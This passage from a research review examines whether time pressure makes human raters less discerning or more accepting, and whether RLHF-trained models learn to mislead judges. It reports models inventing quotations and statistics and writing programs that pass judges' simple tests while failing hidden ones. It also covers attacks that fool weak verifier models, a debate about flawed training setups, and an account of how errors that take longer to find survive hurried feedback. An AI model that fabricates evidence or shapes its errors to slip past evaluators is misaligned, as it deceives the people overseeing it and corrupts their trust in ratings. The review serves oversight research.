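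In both experiments, false statements influenced the recommended punishments whether or not the students were distracted. In the first, the effect was 0.48 standard deviations with distraction and 0.57 without. In the second, it was 1.35 with distraction and 1.00 without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Forty-three people are too few to rule out a modest effect of distraction, but the 1993 experiment found a very large effect, and the first replication had a 99% chance of detecting one that size.

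Distraction worsened the students' memory in both experiments, and not only for false statements. In the first, distracted students also misremembered more of the true statements and more of the statements that had never appeared in the reports. This looks more like judge A's loss of sensitivity than a special difficulty with rejecting falsehoods. The undistracted students also made errors, which suggests that people may go on believing false information even when they have time to reject it.

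The question format may explain some of the other evidence. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, point out that many experiments let people answer only "true" or "false". Someone who is undecided must then guess, and her guess looks like a belief. When Street and Richardson let people say that they were undecided, they no longer appeared to believe by default. Street and Kingstone (2016) found the same with distracted participants, who showed no bias toward believing if they could report their uncertainty.

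A similar problem arises when people can't remember whether a statement was true and have to guess. Lena Nadarevic and Erdfelder suspected that earlier results partly reflected how people guess in this situation, according to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false*. The article also says that people quickly reject a claim such as "soft soap is edible", even while distracted, because they already know better. So a hurried rater may still catch an absurd answer without looking at the source, but she can't rely on prior knowledge when the answer is about an unfamiliar story.

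### Judging news in six or seven seconds

Experiments on news headlines come closer to a rater's task, because nobody tells the judges which headlines are false. In the clearest of them, *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022), 760 Americans judged 32 headlines each. Half of the headlines were true, and all looked like Facebook posts, with a picture and a source. The researchers gave 378 participants six seconds per headline and let the other 382 take as long as they liked. Everyone earned £0.05 per correct judgment, but hurried judges lost that payment if they answered late.

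The six-second limit was fairly mild. In a pilot without a limit, the median judgment took 6.9 seconds, so six seconds would have interrupted somewhat more than half of the judgments. Sultan and colleagues estimated sensitivity and readiness to accept on the same scales as in the invented example. Those estimates cover only headlines that the judges hadn't seen before, but the accuracy figures cover all headlines.

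| | No limit | Six seconds | Estimated change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 69.6% | −3.1 points |
| Sensitivity | 1.44 | 1.17 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.18) |
| Readiness to accept | −0.39 | −0.34 | +0.05 (−0.02 to +0.13) |

Hurried judges were almost a fifth less sensitive to the difference between true and false headlines than unhurried judges. They were not clearly more willing to accept headlines as true, though the interval includes a small shift in that direction. Both groups leaned toward calling headlines false, perhaps because people expect false headlines in an experiment about them.

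For a typical unfamiliar headline, these estimates imply that judges accepted about 13% of false headlines without a time limit and 18% with one, while their acceptance of true headlines fell from about 63% to 60%. Hurried judges therefore accepted roughly a third more false headlines, mostly because they were worse at telling them from true ones. Someone who saw only the results for false headlines might have concluded instead that time limits make people more willing to accept any headline.

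The chance-corrected score under the six-second limit is 0.86, much higher than the 0.35 of judges who had 45 seconds to search a story. A headline takes only a few seconds to read, and judges could use extra time only to think about it. They had no source to check and judged the headline from general knowledge and plausibility.

Judges who thought they had seen a headline before were much more likely to call it true, a difference of 1.50 on the scale that measures readiness to accept. This effect was slightly smaller under the time limit, by 0.17, whereas it should have grown if people relied more on familiarity when they were short of time.

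Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, found a pattern closer to belief by default. In their main experiment, 1,012 people each judged 16 political headlines. About 600 of them judged each headline twice. They had seven seconds for the first answer, the average time people in a pre-test took to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of five dots in a grid while giving it. They then saw the headline again and could revise their answer with no time limit and nothing to remember. The other 400 or so judged each headline once, without a time limit.

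When people reconsidered, they accepted fewer false headlines but about as many true ones. The regression estimates imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by roughly a third. For example, if people had accepted 30% of false headlines at first, they would have accepted about 23% after thinking again. In a pre-test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, people also distinguished true from false better in their later answers.

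In their second answers, people accepted fewer false headlines while their acceptance of true ones didn't change, so their sensitivity rose and their readiness to accept fell. They therefore seem to have both discerned less and accepted more when they answered quickly. However, the quick answers combined a deadline with a memory task, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference was due to time. Reading the headline a second time may also have contributed, as may a suspicion that the researchers wanted people to change their minds.

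Comparing the quick first answers with those of the people who answered only once removes the effect of a second reading. Again, people accepted more false headlines when they were hurried and had dots to remember. But they also accepted fewer true headlines that went against their politics, so their sensitivity fell for those headlines, with no sign of a general rise in acceptance. For headlines that suited their politics, they accepted more of the false ones and about as many of the true ones.

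Unlike Bago and colleagues, Sultan and colleagues estimated sensitivity and acceptance bias separately. They also changed only the time limit, so their result is better evidence about hurrying itself. Neither experiment can show what happens when false claims come from a model trained to win the judges' approval.

### What does a judge do with answers she hasn't checked?

Someone judging a headline sees all the evidence at once, but someone rating a long story may run out of time before reaching the decisive passage. The answer they then give can look like a change in bias.

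Suppose a rater runs out of time with half of the answers unchecked. She judges the checked half as accurately as an unhurried rater would. She has no evidence about the rest, so she needs some rule for what to say about them.

| Rule for unchecked answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Calculated d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call them all right | 95% | 60% | 67.5% | 1.39 |
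| Toss a coin | 70% | 35% | 67.5% | 0.91 |
| Call them all wrong | 45% | 10% | 67.5% | 1.16 |

The rater has the same evidence in every row, and her accuracy is the same because half of the answers are right. But she accepts six times as many wrong answers if she calls unchecked answers right. An experiment could therefore find that hurried judges accept more or fewer answers, depending on what its participants do when they haven't found anything.

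The calculated d′ also changes from row to row, although the rater has learned the same amount each time. The standard formula assumes that every answer gives her some impression, strong or weak, of whether it is right. Here, half of the answers give her a good impression and the other half give her none. So d′ and acceptance bias are harder to separate for long texts than in an experiment with headlines.

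### Which failure has better evidence?

The evidence that hurried judges discern less is much stronger than the evidence that they accept more. Sultan and colleagues found a loss of sensitivity when they imposed a time limit and changed nothing else. Masson's hurried readers also lost sensitivity when judging statements about a text, as did Rafiei and Rahnev's participants when judging the tilt of a striped patch.

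The QuALITY results support the same conclusion. Judges had to choose one of four answers, so being more willing to accept answers in general couldn't affect their accuracy. That therefore can't explain why judges with 45 seconds did so much worse than judges without a limit.

The evidence that hurrying makes people accept more is mixed. The 1993 time-pressure experiment supports it, and so do parts of the experiment by Bago and colleagues. But Sultan and colleagues found no clear shift, and neither did the replications of the crime-report experiment, though those used distraction instead of a time limit. Hurried raters might still become more lenient if they usually accept whatever they haven't had time to check. That seems plausible when most of a model's answers are right, but these experiments didn't test it.

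Some studies that seem to support one side don't show whether hurried judges discern less or accept more. In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, people told to read slowly noticed more conflicts between a text and what they remembered than people told to read quickly. The slow readers may have compared the text with their memory more carefully. But the instruction may also have made them suspicious, in which case they would also have reported more conflicts that weren't there.

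### What can fix each problem?

A company can correct a lenient judge by telling her to be stricter, or by docking her pay more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one. Suppose judges A and B both become stricter until they accept only 20% of wrong answers, as the unhurried judge does, and their sensitivity doesn't change.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy |
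|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 40% | 75% | 67.5% |
| A, after | 20% | 53% | 67% |
| B, before | 40% | 97% | 78.5% |
| B, after | 20% | 90% | 85% |

Judge B recovers completely. Judge A catches more of the wrong answers, but she now rejects nearly half of the right ones, and her accuracy falls slightly. No standard would raise her accuracy above 68%, because she doesn't have the evidence to do better.

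*Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* found the same limitation in a memory experiment. Participants had to respond at a signal, and they made a certain kind of false recognition most often when the signal came early. Warning them about this error made them more cautious overall but didn't make the error less frequent.

Making judge A stricter can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the stricter standard prevents 20 false acceptances but adds about 22 false rejections. If a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection, the stricter standard reduces total harm. A company that screens medical answers might want it, while one that only needs a fair estimate of a model's accuracy would gain nothing.

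Incentives can also raise sensitivity if they change how much a judge reads. In their single-turn debate experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with a story, compared with 45 seconds in the test by Pang and colleagues. Many of the judges stopped well before the limit, and better pay for correct answers might have persuaded them to use the remaining time. But a bonus can't help a judge who already uses every second, because she needs either more time or someone to show her the relevant passage.

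A company could find out which problem it has by mixing answers it knows to be right or wrong into the raters' work and measuring how often they accept each kind. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it could estimate judge A's d′ to within about 0.4, enough to tell her from judge B. To reliably detect a loss as small as the one in the headline experiment, it would need roughly 900 judgments of right answers and 900 of wrong ones under each time limit.

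## What happens when the answers come from a model trained to win approval?

In the main experiment on this question, people made more mistakes when judging a model's answers after it was trained with RLHF than before. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave judges 3 minutes to check an answer about a long text or 10 minutes to check a program. In one version of the reading task, the judges were wrong more often than if they had guessed. Critics later found serious problems in how the researchers trained the reading models, so the results for programs are now the stronger evidence.

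### How did the researchers train the models?

The reading task used QuALITY questions with two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs to solve coding problems from the APPS dataset, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as right only if it passed every test.

Wen and colleagues trained small models (7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Deepseek-Coder), first on example answers and then with RLHF. Paying people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they used an automatic scoring rule instead.

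For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. The task-specific one learned from human ratings that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, covering answers and arguments about QuALITY stories. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

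The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot often checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63). Actual correctness predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

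### How much worse did the judges get?

The 35 readers were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the passage, the question, both options, and the model's answer with its argument. The 10 programmers were students who could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped people who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model. The judges evaluated answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

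| Task and reward | Errors before | Errors after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The false acceptance rates cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so the rise isn't due to the trained model failing on different questions. A judgment of "unsure" counted as a rejection.

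RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, so changes in approvals and errors show where the judges' new mistakes came from. Accepting one more wrong answer adds an approval and an error, while accepting one more right answer adds an approval and removes an error. If correctness stayed the same, then out of every 100 programs, judges accepted about 14 more wrong ones after RLHF and the same number of right ones. With the general reading reward, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers and 1 more right one.

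With the task-specific reward, the judges accepted about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones, so they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

Error rates rose for most judges, so a few gullible ones don't explain the results. They rose for 71% of the readers when the model was trained with the task-specific reward, for 76% when it was trained with the general one, and for 90% of the programmers. Readers also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. The programmers usually said they were 75% sure, perhaps because they knew that hard programs often have hidden bugs.

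### Why were some judges worse than guessing?

A short time limit alone can lower accuracy on two-option questions only to 50%. With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, so something must have drawn them to the wrong answers. The model's arguments are the obvious explanation, since the passages and questions had not changed.

If 91.2% accuracy is the ceiling, as for the unhurried QuALITY judges, the chance-corrected score fell from 0.17 to −0.21. With 250 questions, chance could move the error rate by about six percentage points either way, so the exact values are uncertain, but the judges were probably worse than guessing. With the general reward, the error rate of 48.2% was about the same as guessing.

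The judges did badly even before the model went through RLHF. They were wrong 42.9% of the time, compared with roughly 33% for Parrish and colleagues' judges, who had only 90 seconds with the text and read no argument. The judges and questions differed between the studies, but reading a one-sided argument may be worse than reading none, even with twice as much time.

A majority vote wouldn't help, since it lowers accuracy on any question that misleads most judges.

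### Which errors got past the judges?

Both reading models invented evidence, but before RLHF it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and afterward it was more convincing. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model backed its wrong answer with fabricated quotations full of figures about economic benefits. A judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

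A judge could catch an invented quotation with a single search, but would have to think to search for it. Other arguments contained real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, so finding them in the passage would only have made the judge more confident in that answer.

RLHF also removed some obvious warning signs. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to notice.

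Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five tests a judge wrote. One program passed four of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. It would have passed four tests drawn at random from that set about 0.5% of the time, so the judge's tests must have been much easier than average. Writing more tests like them would probably have helped little.

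The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each problem was.

### Was the time limit to blame?

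Wen and colleagues imposed time limits but didn't vary them. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). Lack of effort therefore doesn't explain why judges did worse, but we can't tell from the experiment how they would have done with more time.

The published results fit two possibilities. If readers given an hour would have misjudged 10% of answers both before and after RLHF, then RLHF produced errors that readers miss in three minutes but catch in an hour. If they would have misjudged 10% before RLHF and 25% after, then the model's arguments also mislead careful readers.

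The experiment also doesn't show that hurried feedback taught the models to mislead, because the judges behind the task-specific reward had no time limit. Khan and colleagues instead withheld the story from them, so they had to rely on arguments and on quotations that a tool had checked against the text.

Chatbot Arena users choose how long to take, and Wen and colleagues suggest that a minute is typical. The programming reward imitated judges' habit of writing simple tests. This reward comes closest to hurried feedback, but people may write simple tests because good ones are hard to think of.

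The researchers also trained models using true correctness as the reward, then had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. False acceptance rose much less than with the original rewards, so the flaws in those rewards seem to have caused most of the increase, though the comparison is less clear for the reading questions. Rewarding only the choice of option did nothing to improve the arguments, and many judges chose "unsure", which counted as rejecting the answer.

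Rewarding correctness can also make answers harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 75 people a fixed limit of 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school math problem. As they trained one model only to reach the right final answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and judges became slower and less accurate. Its training didn't reward approval, so a fall in judges' accuracy after training doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to persuade them.

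### Could the reading model have learned to be right?

The main criticism comes from researchers who had planned to build on the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story during training, about a tenth of the average length. Neither reward model received any of the story. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, and for 88.6% of the training questions the result was no.

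A model trained this way usually can't find the right answer by reading, and the reward model can't check whether it did. But the model can still score higher by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

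To see which change mattered, they took the full story away again but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Correctness stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. But correctness no longer fell as the reward rose, although it had fallen when they repeated the original training. So even with shortened stories, the decline depended on the particular model or prompts.

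This is strong evidence against treating the reading results as typical of RLHF. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the corrected model would mislead judges less often when it was wrong. If judges still accepted 70% of its wrong answers, about 20 of every 100 answers would be wrong and accepted, compared with 35 when half of the answers are wrong. That large improvement would come entirely from the model being wrong less often.

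The original model may also have had a way to improve. The reading model got better when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. If it saw the same shortened stories, it may have learned from the answer options alone, as the model without the text did in Pang and colleagues' tests.

The critics didn't rerun the task-specific or programming versions. The task-specific version has the same flaw, since its reward model also worked without the story. The flaws in the programming version were less severe. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But the reward came from running real tests, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

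In a reply published with the criticism, Wen and colleagues defend the flawed rewards as a deliberate design choice. They point out that they never instructed the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. They also argue that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say they withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer.

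That last argument exaggerates the effect of a time limit. A hurried judge can still search the story for a name or a quotation, but the reward model had no story to search. The original paper also described its methods as standard, and readers could easily have missed this restriction. Its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include a passage, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

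Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they dispute how much this experiment shows about models trained on ratings from paid judges.

### Does training on hurried ratings favor errors that take longer to find?

Training a model on hurried ratings could teach it to make errors that take longer to find than the time limit allows, even if nobody intends this. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are right, 25 contain an error that takes seconds to find, and 25 contain one that takes many minutes. Hurried judges accept 90% of the right answers, 10% of those with quick-to-find errors and 60% of those with slow-to-find errors. The model's developer keeps the accepted answers and trains the model to produce the same mix as in that set. Real RLHF is more complicated,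 but it also makes approved answers more common.

The last row of the table shows the same process with unhurried judges, who accept 95% of right answers and 5% of answers with either kind of error.

| Ratings used in training | Right answers | Quick-to-find errors | Slow-to-find errors | Wrong answers a hurried judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Hurried | 72% | 4% | 24% | 53% |
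| Unhurried | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 35% |

Training a model on hurried ratings makes it right more often, but its remaining errors are harder to catch. Almost all of the errors that judges can find quickly disappear, while those that take longer to find stay nearly as common as before. As a result, the judges' false acceptance rate rises from 35% to 53%, even though their standards don't change.

Correctness improves here because hurried judges still prefer right answers. If the ratings were unrelated to correctness, the model would become more persuasive but not more correct. The original reading experiment was similar to this second case, since its reward models never saw the story.

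The argument depends on five premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Have researchers tested it? |
|---|---|
| Hurried judges miss some kinds of error much more often than others | Partly |
| The ratings used in training contain the same blind spots | Partly, for programs |
| Training increases the share of errors that the ratings miss | Yes, with several flawed rewards |
| New judges under a time limit also miss those errors | Yes, but with flawed experiments |
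| Unhurried ratings would prevent the problem | No |

Imposed time limits make judges miss more errors, but there is only weak evidence that judges start missing some kinds much sooner than others as the limits tighten. Wen and colleagues showed that whether a program passed two easy tests predicted judges' approval better than whether it was correct. They didn't show that judges would have caught more errors with extra time.

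There is better evidence that training exploits a weak judge. Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model only to convince a small model that its math solutions were right. They counted an attack as successful if the large model's own accuracy fell below 20%. These attacks kept working against judges a thousandth of the large model's size until those judges had been through several rounds of training. Against judges ten times that size, after the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps. An imperfect judge can therefore prevent this if it is hard enough to fool.

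Khan and colleagues found a similar effect without training the model further. They had it argue for an assigned answer and selected its most persuasive arguments. This helped wrong answers more than right ones, and the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, became less accurate. When two models argued for opposing answers, the selection helped right answers more, and judging accuracy rose. The judges were models that lacked information, so the result supports the argument about weak judges but not specifically about hurried people.

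*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a mathematical version of the argument, in which people rate an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. If none of the truly best systems gets the best ratings, the top-rated system must make its performance look better than it was, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or do both. A judge who reads a tenth of a story also has a partial view, but the theorem doesn't include a time limit.

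The trained models misled Wen and colleagues' judges even though those judges had played no part in training. In a pilot by Kirchner and colleagues, 10 people with a minute per solution also became less accurate at judging wrong solutions from a model trained to fool a small model. The researchers call this pilot potentially flawed because people judged solutions from earlier training rounds first, over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

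None of these experiments compared hurried with unhurried ratings. Researchers could test the difference by having people rate the same answers under a limit of either one minute or thirty, then training one copy of a model on each set of ratings. New judges would evaluate answers from both copies under both limits. If hurried ratings are the problem, the model trained on them should make more errors that judges miss in one minute but catch in thirty. Both the model and the judges would need access to the full source, or the experiment would repeat the flaw in the reading task.

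### What have newer studies found?

The error rates above come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to how often people miss errors by current models. Even in 2024, a language model that could read the full story answered 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' difficult two-option questions correctly. Better models give fewer wrong answers, but judges may find the remaining ones harder to spot.

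*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the claim that RLHF can increase both approval and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a set of marketplace scenarios, four kinds of misleading language became more common: vague "weasel words", empty rhetoric, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and the other two by about 4% each. These figures measure what the model wrote, so they don't show whether a judge with three minutes would notice the misleading language.

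Other researchers have tried to make answers easier to check instead of more likable. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for solutions both correct and convincing to a small model, while training the small model to resist deliberately wrong solutions. As the training went on, people with 45 seconds judged the model's solutions faster and more accurately. But the model solved only 60% of the math problems, compared with 80% for a model trained purely for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026).

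That paper proposes using one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. The solver could then be trained only for correctness. But the rewrite would have to be faithful to the original solution. If the second model corrected a faulty step without flagging the change, the judge would be checking sound reasoning that the solver never used.

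## Can help from an AI make up for lost time?

A language model can process a 5,000-word story in seconds, so it might do the searching that a hurried judge has no time for. In their five-minute QuALITY test, Bowman and colleagues found that readers got 48.6% of the questions right on their own and 76.8% with help from a chatbot. If the ceiling is 91.2%, as it was for unhurried QuALITY readers, the chatbot raised the chance-corrected score from 0.36 to 0.78 and made up for about two-thirds of the accuracy that readers had lost to the time limit. But written arguments didn't help readers with the same limit, and in an experiment with logic puzzles, a timer made people follow flawed AI advice more often.

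### Five minutes with a chatbot

The chatbot ran on a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Each conversation opened with the full story, which the reader could also scroll through and search. The conversation didn't include the question, so the reader had to type or paste it in. When the five minutes ran out, the software submitted whichever of the four answers the reader had selected.

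| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Readers alone | 48.6% |
| Readers alone, pooled vote | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 66.9% |
| Readers with the model | 76.8% |
| Readers with the model, pooled vote | 86.0% |

For the best prompting, the researchers had the model reason through each question 20 times and used the attempt that an automatic rating model scored highest. The human figures come from four people, who each answered 100 questions with the chatbot and a different 100 without it.

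Readers with the chatbot beat the model by 10 to 18 points, so they did more than copy its answers. The instructions had warned them not to copy, explaining that someone who just asked the chatbot for the answer would be right less than three-quarters of the time. Raters who don't get such a warning may trust an assistant more.

The choice of readers also affected the size of the gain. Bowman and colleagues excluded the speed-reader who scored 89% unaided because they were testing whether a model can help people with tasks they do badly on their own. They acknowledge that leaving out such people makes it harder to notice when the chatbot doesn't help. If the speed-reader had also scored 89% with the chatbot, the average gain would have been about 23 points instead of 28.

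Readers also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of using the chatbot worked. A rater judging new answers gets no such feedback. The feedback doesn't seem to have produced steady improvement. Across these readers and a second group that answered exam questions, accuracy with the chatbot rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But readers could have learned the most useful lessons from the first few questions.

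Everyone used the chatbot for their first 100 questions and worked alone on the next 100, so practice should have raised the unaided scores relative to the aided ones.

Pooling the four readers' answers added 9 points when they had the chatbot and only 1.4 when they didn't. But four people with five minutes each spend up to 20 minutes together, and one person can read the whole story in 15 to 30 minutes. Since unhurried readers got 91.2% right, the pooled vote saved little work, if any. It would mainly help a company that needs an answer within five minutes.

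### Quotations that readers could check

The readers' favorite method was to ask the chatbot a question and then ask for a quotation from the story that contained the answer. They could search the story for the quotation to confirm it was real, then read the lines around it. Even when the chatbot paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that readers could search for.

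An AI assistant can save a lot of time on the errors that take longest to find. In the ferry example, a rater might have to read for 25 minutes before finding the council's vote. If an assistant quotes the sentence about the vote, she can check it with one search.

A quotation can also be irrelevant. One question was about what had gone wrong for a character named Dennis because he spent a night in the "Jovian Chamber". The chatbot correctly replied that a space pirate had escaped, but the passage it quoted was about Dennis rereading a letter and didn't mention the escape. The reader then asked whether Dennis had been mugged, had a girlfriend or had gone into rehab. These details distinguished the four options, and the reader chose the right one.

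Readers found the chatbot less useful for interpretation. When they asked about a story's message, for example, it tended to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text. Readers can't settle such questions with a search, because the evidence may be spread across the whole story.

The time limit may also have discouraged some checks. People who used the chatbot for exam questions had no limit, and they often asked about each option in a new conversation so that its answers wouldn't justify earlier mistakes. They restarted the conversation 2.0 times per question on average, compared with 0.1 times for the QuALITY readers. The tasks also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

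These checks didn't always work even without a time limit. One exam question asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. In separate conversations, the chatbot denied that it was the hands-off style or the authoritarian style. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". Bowman and colleagues give this as an example of people accepting a false claim because it sounds confident and plausible. The chatbot made the same mistake consistently, and the participant had no source to check it against.

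QuALITY readers did have a source, but they also made confident mistakes. Their pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, but was right on only 88% of those, so about 11 of the 14 pooled mistakes came with maximum confidence. This is partly because the pooling formula multiplies the readers' probabilities as if their mistakes were independent, while readers who consult the same chatbot can easily make the same mistake.

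The published averages give only a minimum for how well readers did on the questions the chatbot got wrong. On its own, the model missed about 41 questions in 100. Even if readers got all of the other 59 right, they must also have got about 18 of those 41 right, or 43%, to reach their overall score of 76.8%. If the model's score with the best prompting is a better guide to what it told readers, the minimum is 10 out of 33, or 30%. Both minimums are below the 48.6% of all questions that readers got right without the chatbot. So it's possible that the chatbot helped readers a lot on average but made them worse at the questions it got wrong.

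### Why didn't written arguments help?

Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study tested arguments instead of conversation. Professional writers argued for each of two options, one right and one wrong, and other writers then wrote counterarguments. The 16 judges had up to five minutes for a first judgment and up to five more after seeing the counterarguments. For other questions, judges saw only the text and the writers' snippets.

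Judges could also abstain. Under the simple incentive, they earned $0.60 for a confident right answer, lost $0.60 for a confident wrong one and earned $0.15 for abstaining. It therefore paid to answer if they were at least 60% sure. The researchers later changed the amounts so that it paid to answer only if they were at least 75% sure. The table gives the results of the first judgment.

| Incentive | Judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of answers given |
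|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure | Text and snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Answer if 60% sure | Text, snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Answer if 75% sure | Text and snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Answer if 75% sure | Text, snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

Under the simple incentive, judges who read arguments were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and 16 judges are too few to rule out a small effect in either direction. But the study would probably have detected a benefit as large as the chatbot's. Counterarguments didn't help either. After reading them, judges were right 72.2% of the time under the simple incentive.

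The arguments gave judges little to go on, but poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, and those for the right answer averaged 7.5, compared with 7.2 for those for the wrong one. The reason may be that the two sides scored so similarly.

When the incentives favored answering only if at least 75% sure, judges gave fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones. Without arguments, abstentions rose by 15 percentage points, while right answers fell by 11.5 points and wrong ones by 3.4. If the questions were equally hard under both incentives, about 77% of the answers that judges held back would have been right, only slightly below the 82% accuracy of the answers they still gave. Judges therefore had little idea which of their answers were wrong. This weakens the case for the earlier suggestion of giving hurried raters an "I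 did not find it" button, although these judges had snippets and more time than many raters get.

In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they also avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive or thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded better. The researchers had to reassure them that they wouldn't lose the work for abstaining often.

A second look helped the more cautious judges. When they saw no arguments, their right answers rose from 63.3% on the first judgment to 66.7% on the second, abstentions fell from 23.0% to 19.6%, and wrong answers stayed at 13.7%. The pattern was similar with arguments. The judges had both more time and more snippets for the second judgment, so either could explain the improvement.

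The arguments may have added little because both groups already had the snippets. In the single-turn study, snippets had raised accuracy, but adding arguments hadn't raised it further. A snippet shortens the judge's search and takes seconds to read. An argument gives her more claims to check, some of which may depend on passages it doesn't quote. With arguments on both sides, she has roughly twice as much to check in the same five minutes.

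This explanation also fits how readers used the chatbot, but nobody randomly assigned them to ask for quotations. Readers could also ask the chatbot follow-up questions, and it usually favored the right answer, while the writers argued equally for both answers. Either difference could explain much of the contrast between the two studies.

### When judges can't see the text

Arguments helped much more in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had only arguments and checked quotations, not the story. Judges who saw only a question and its two options were right 60% of the time. Judges were right 78% of the time in consultancy, where one model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half of the time, and 88% of the time in debates, where two models argued for opposite answers.

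The 28-point gain from debates is relative to judges without any text, so it doesn't show how much debates would help a hurried judge. The judges in the single-turn study had only 90 seconds to search the text, and their accuracy was already above 60%. A hurried judge can also look for evidence that neither side has mentioned, while judges in the debates depended on the models to bring it up.

Reading a debate may still take less time than reading the story. The transcripts had at most 900 words, which take about three to five minutes to read. Across the whole project, judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, or roughly nine minutes each. That average includes judgments where people could question the models and judgments without any transcript. The experiment didn't include judges who had nine minutes with the story itself, so it can't show whether they would do better reading a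 debate or searching the story in that time.

Much of the help seems to have come from quotations here too. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also tested GPT-4-Turbo as the judge with different parts of the transcripts. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Without quotations, a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. People may respond differently, but the result suggests that arguments can make accurate quotations less useful.

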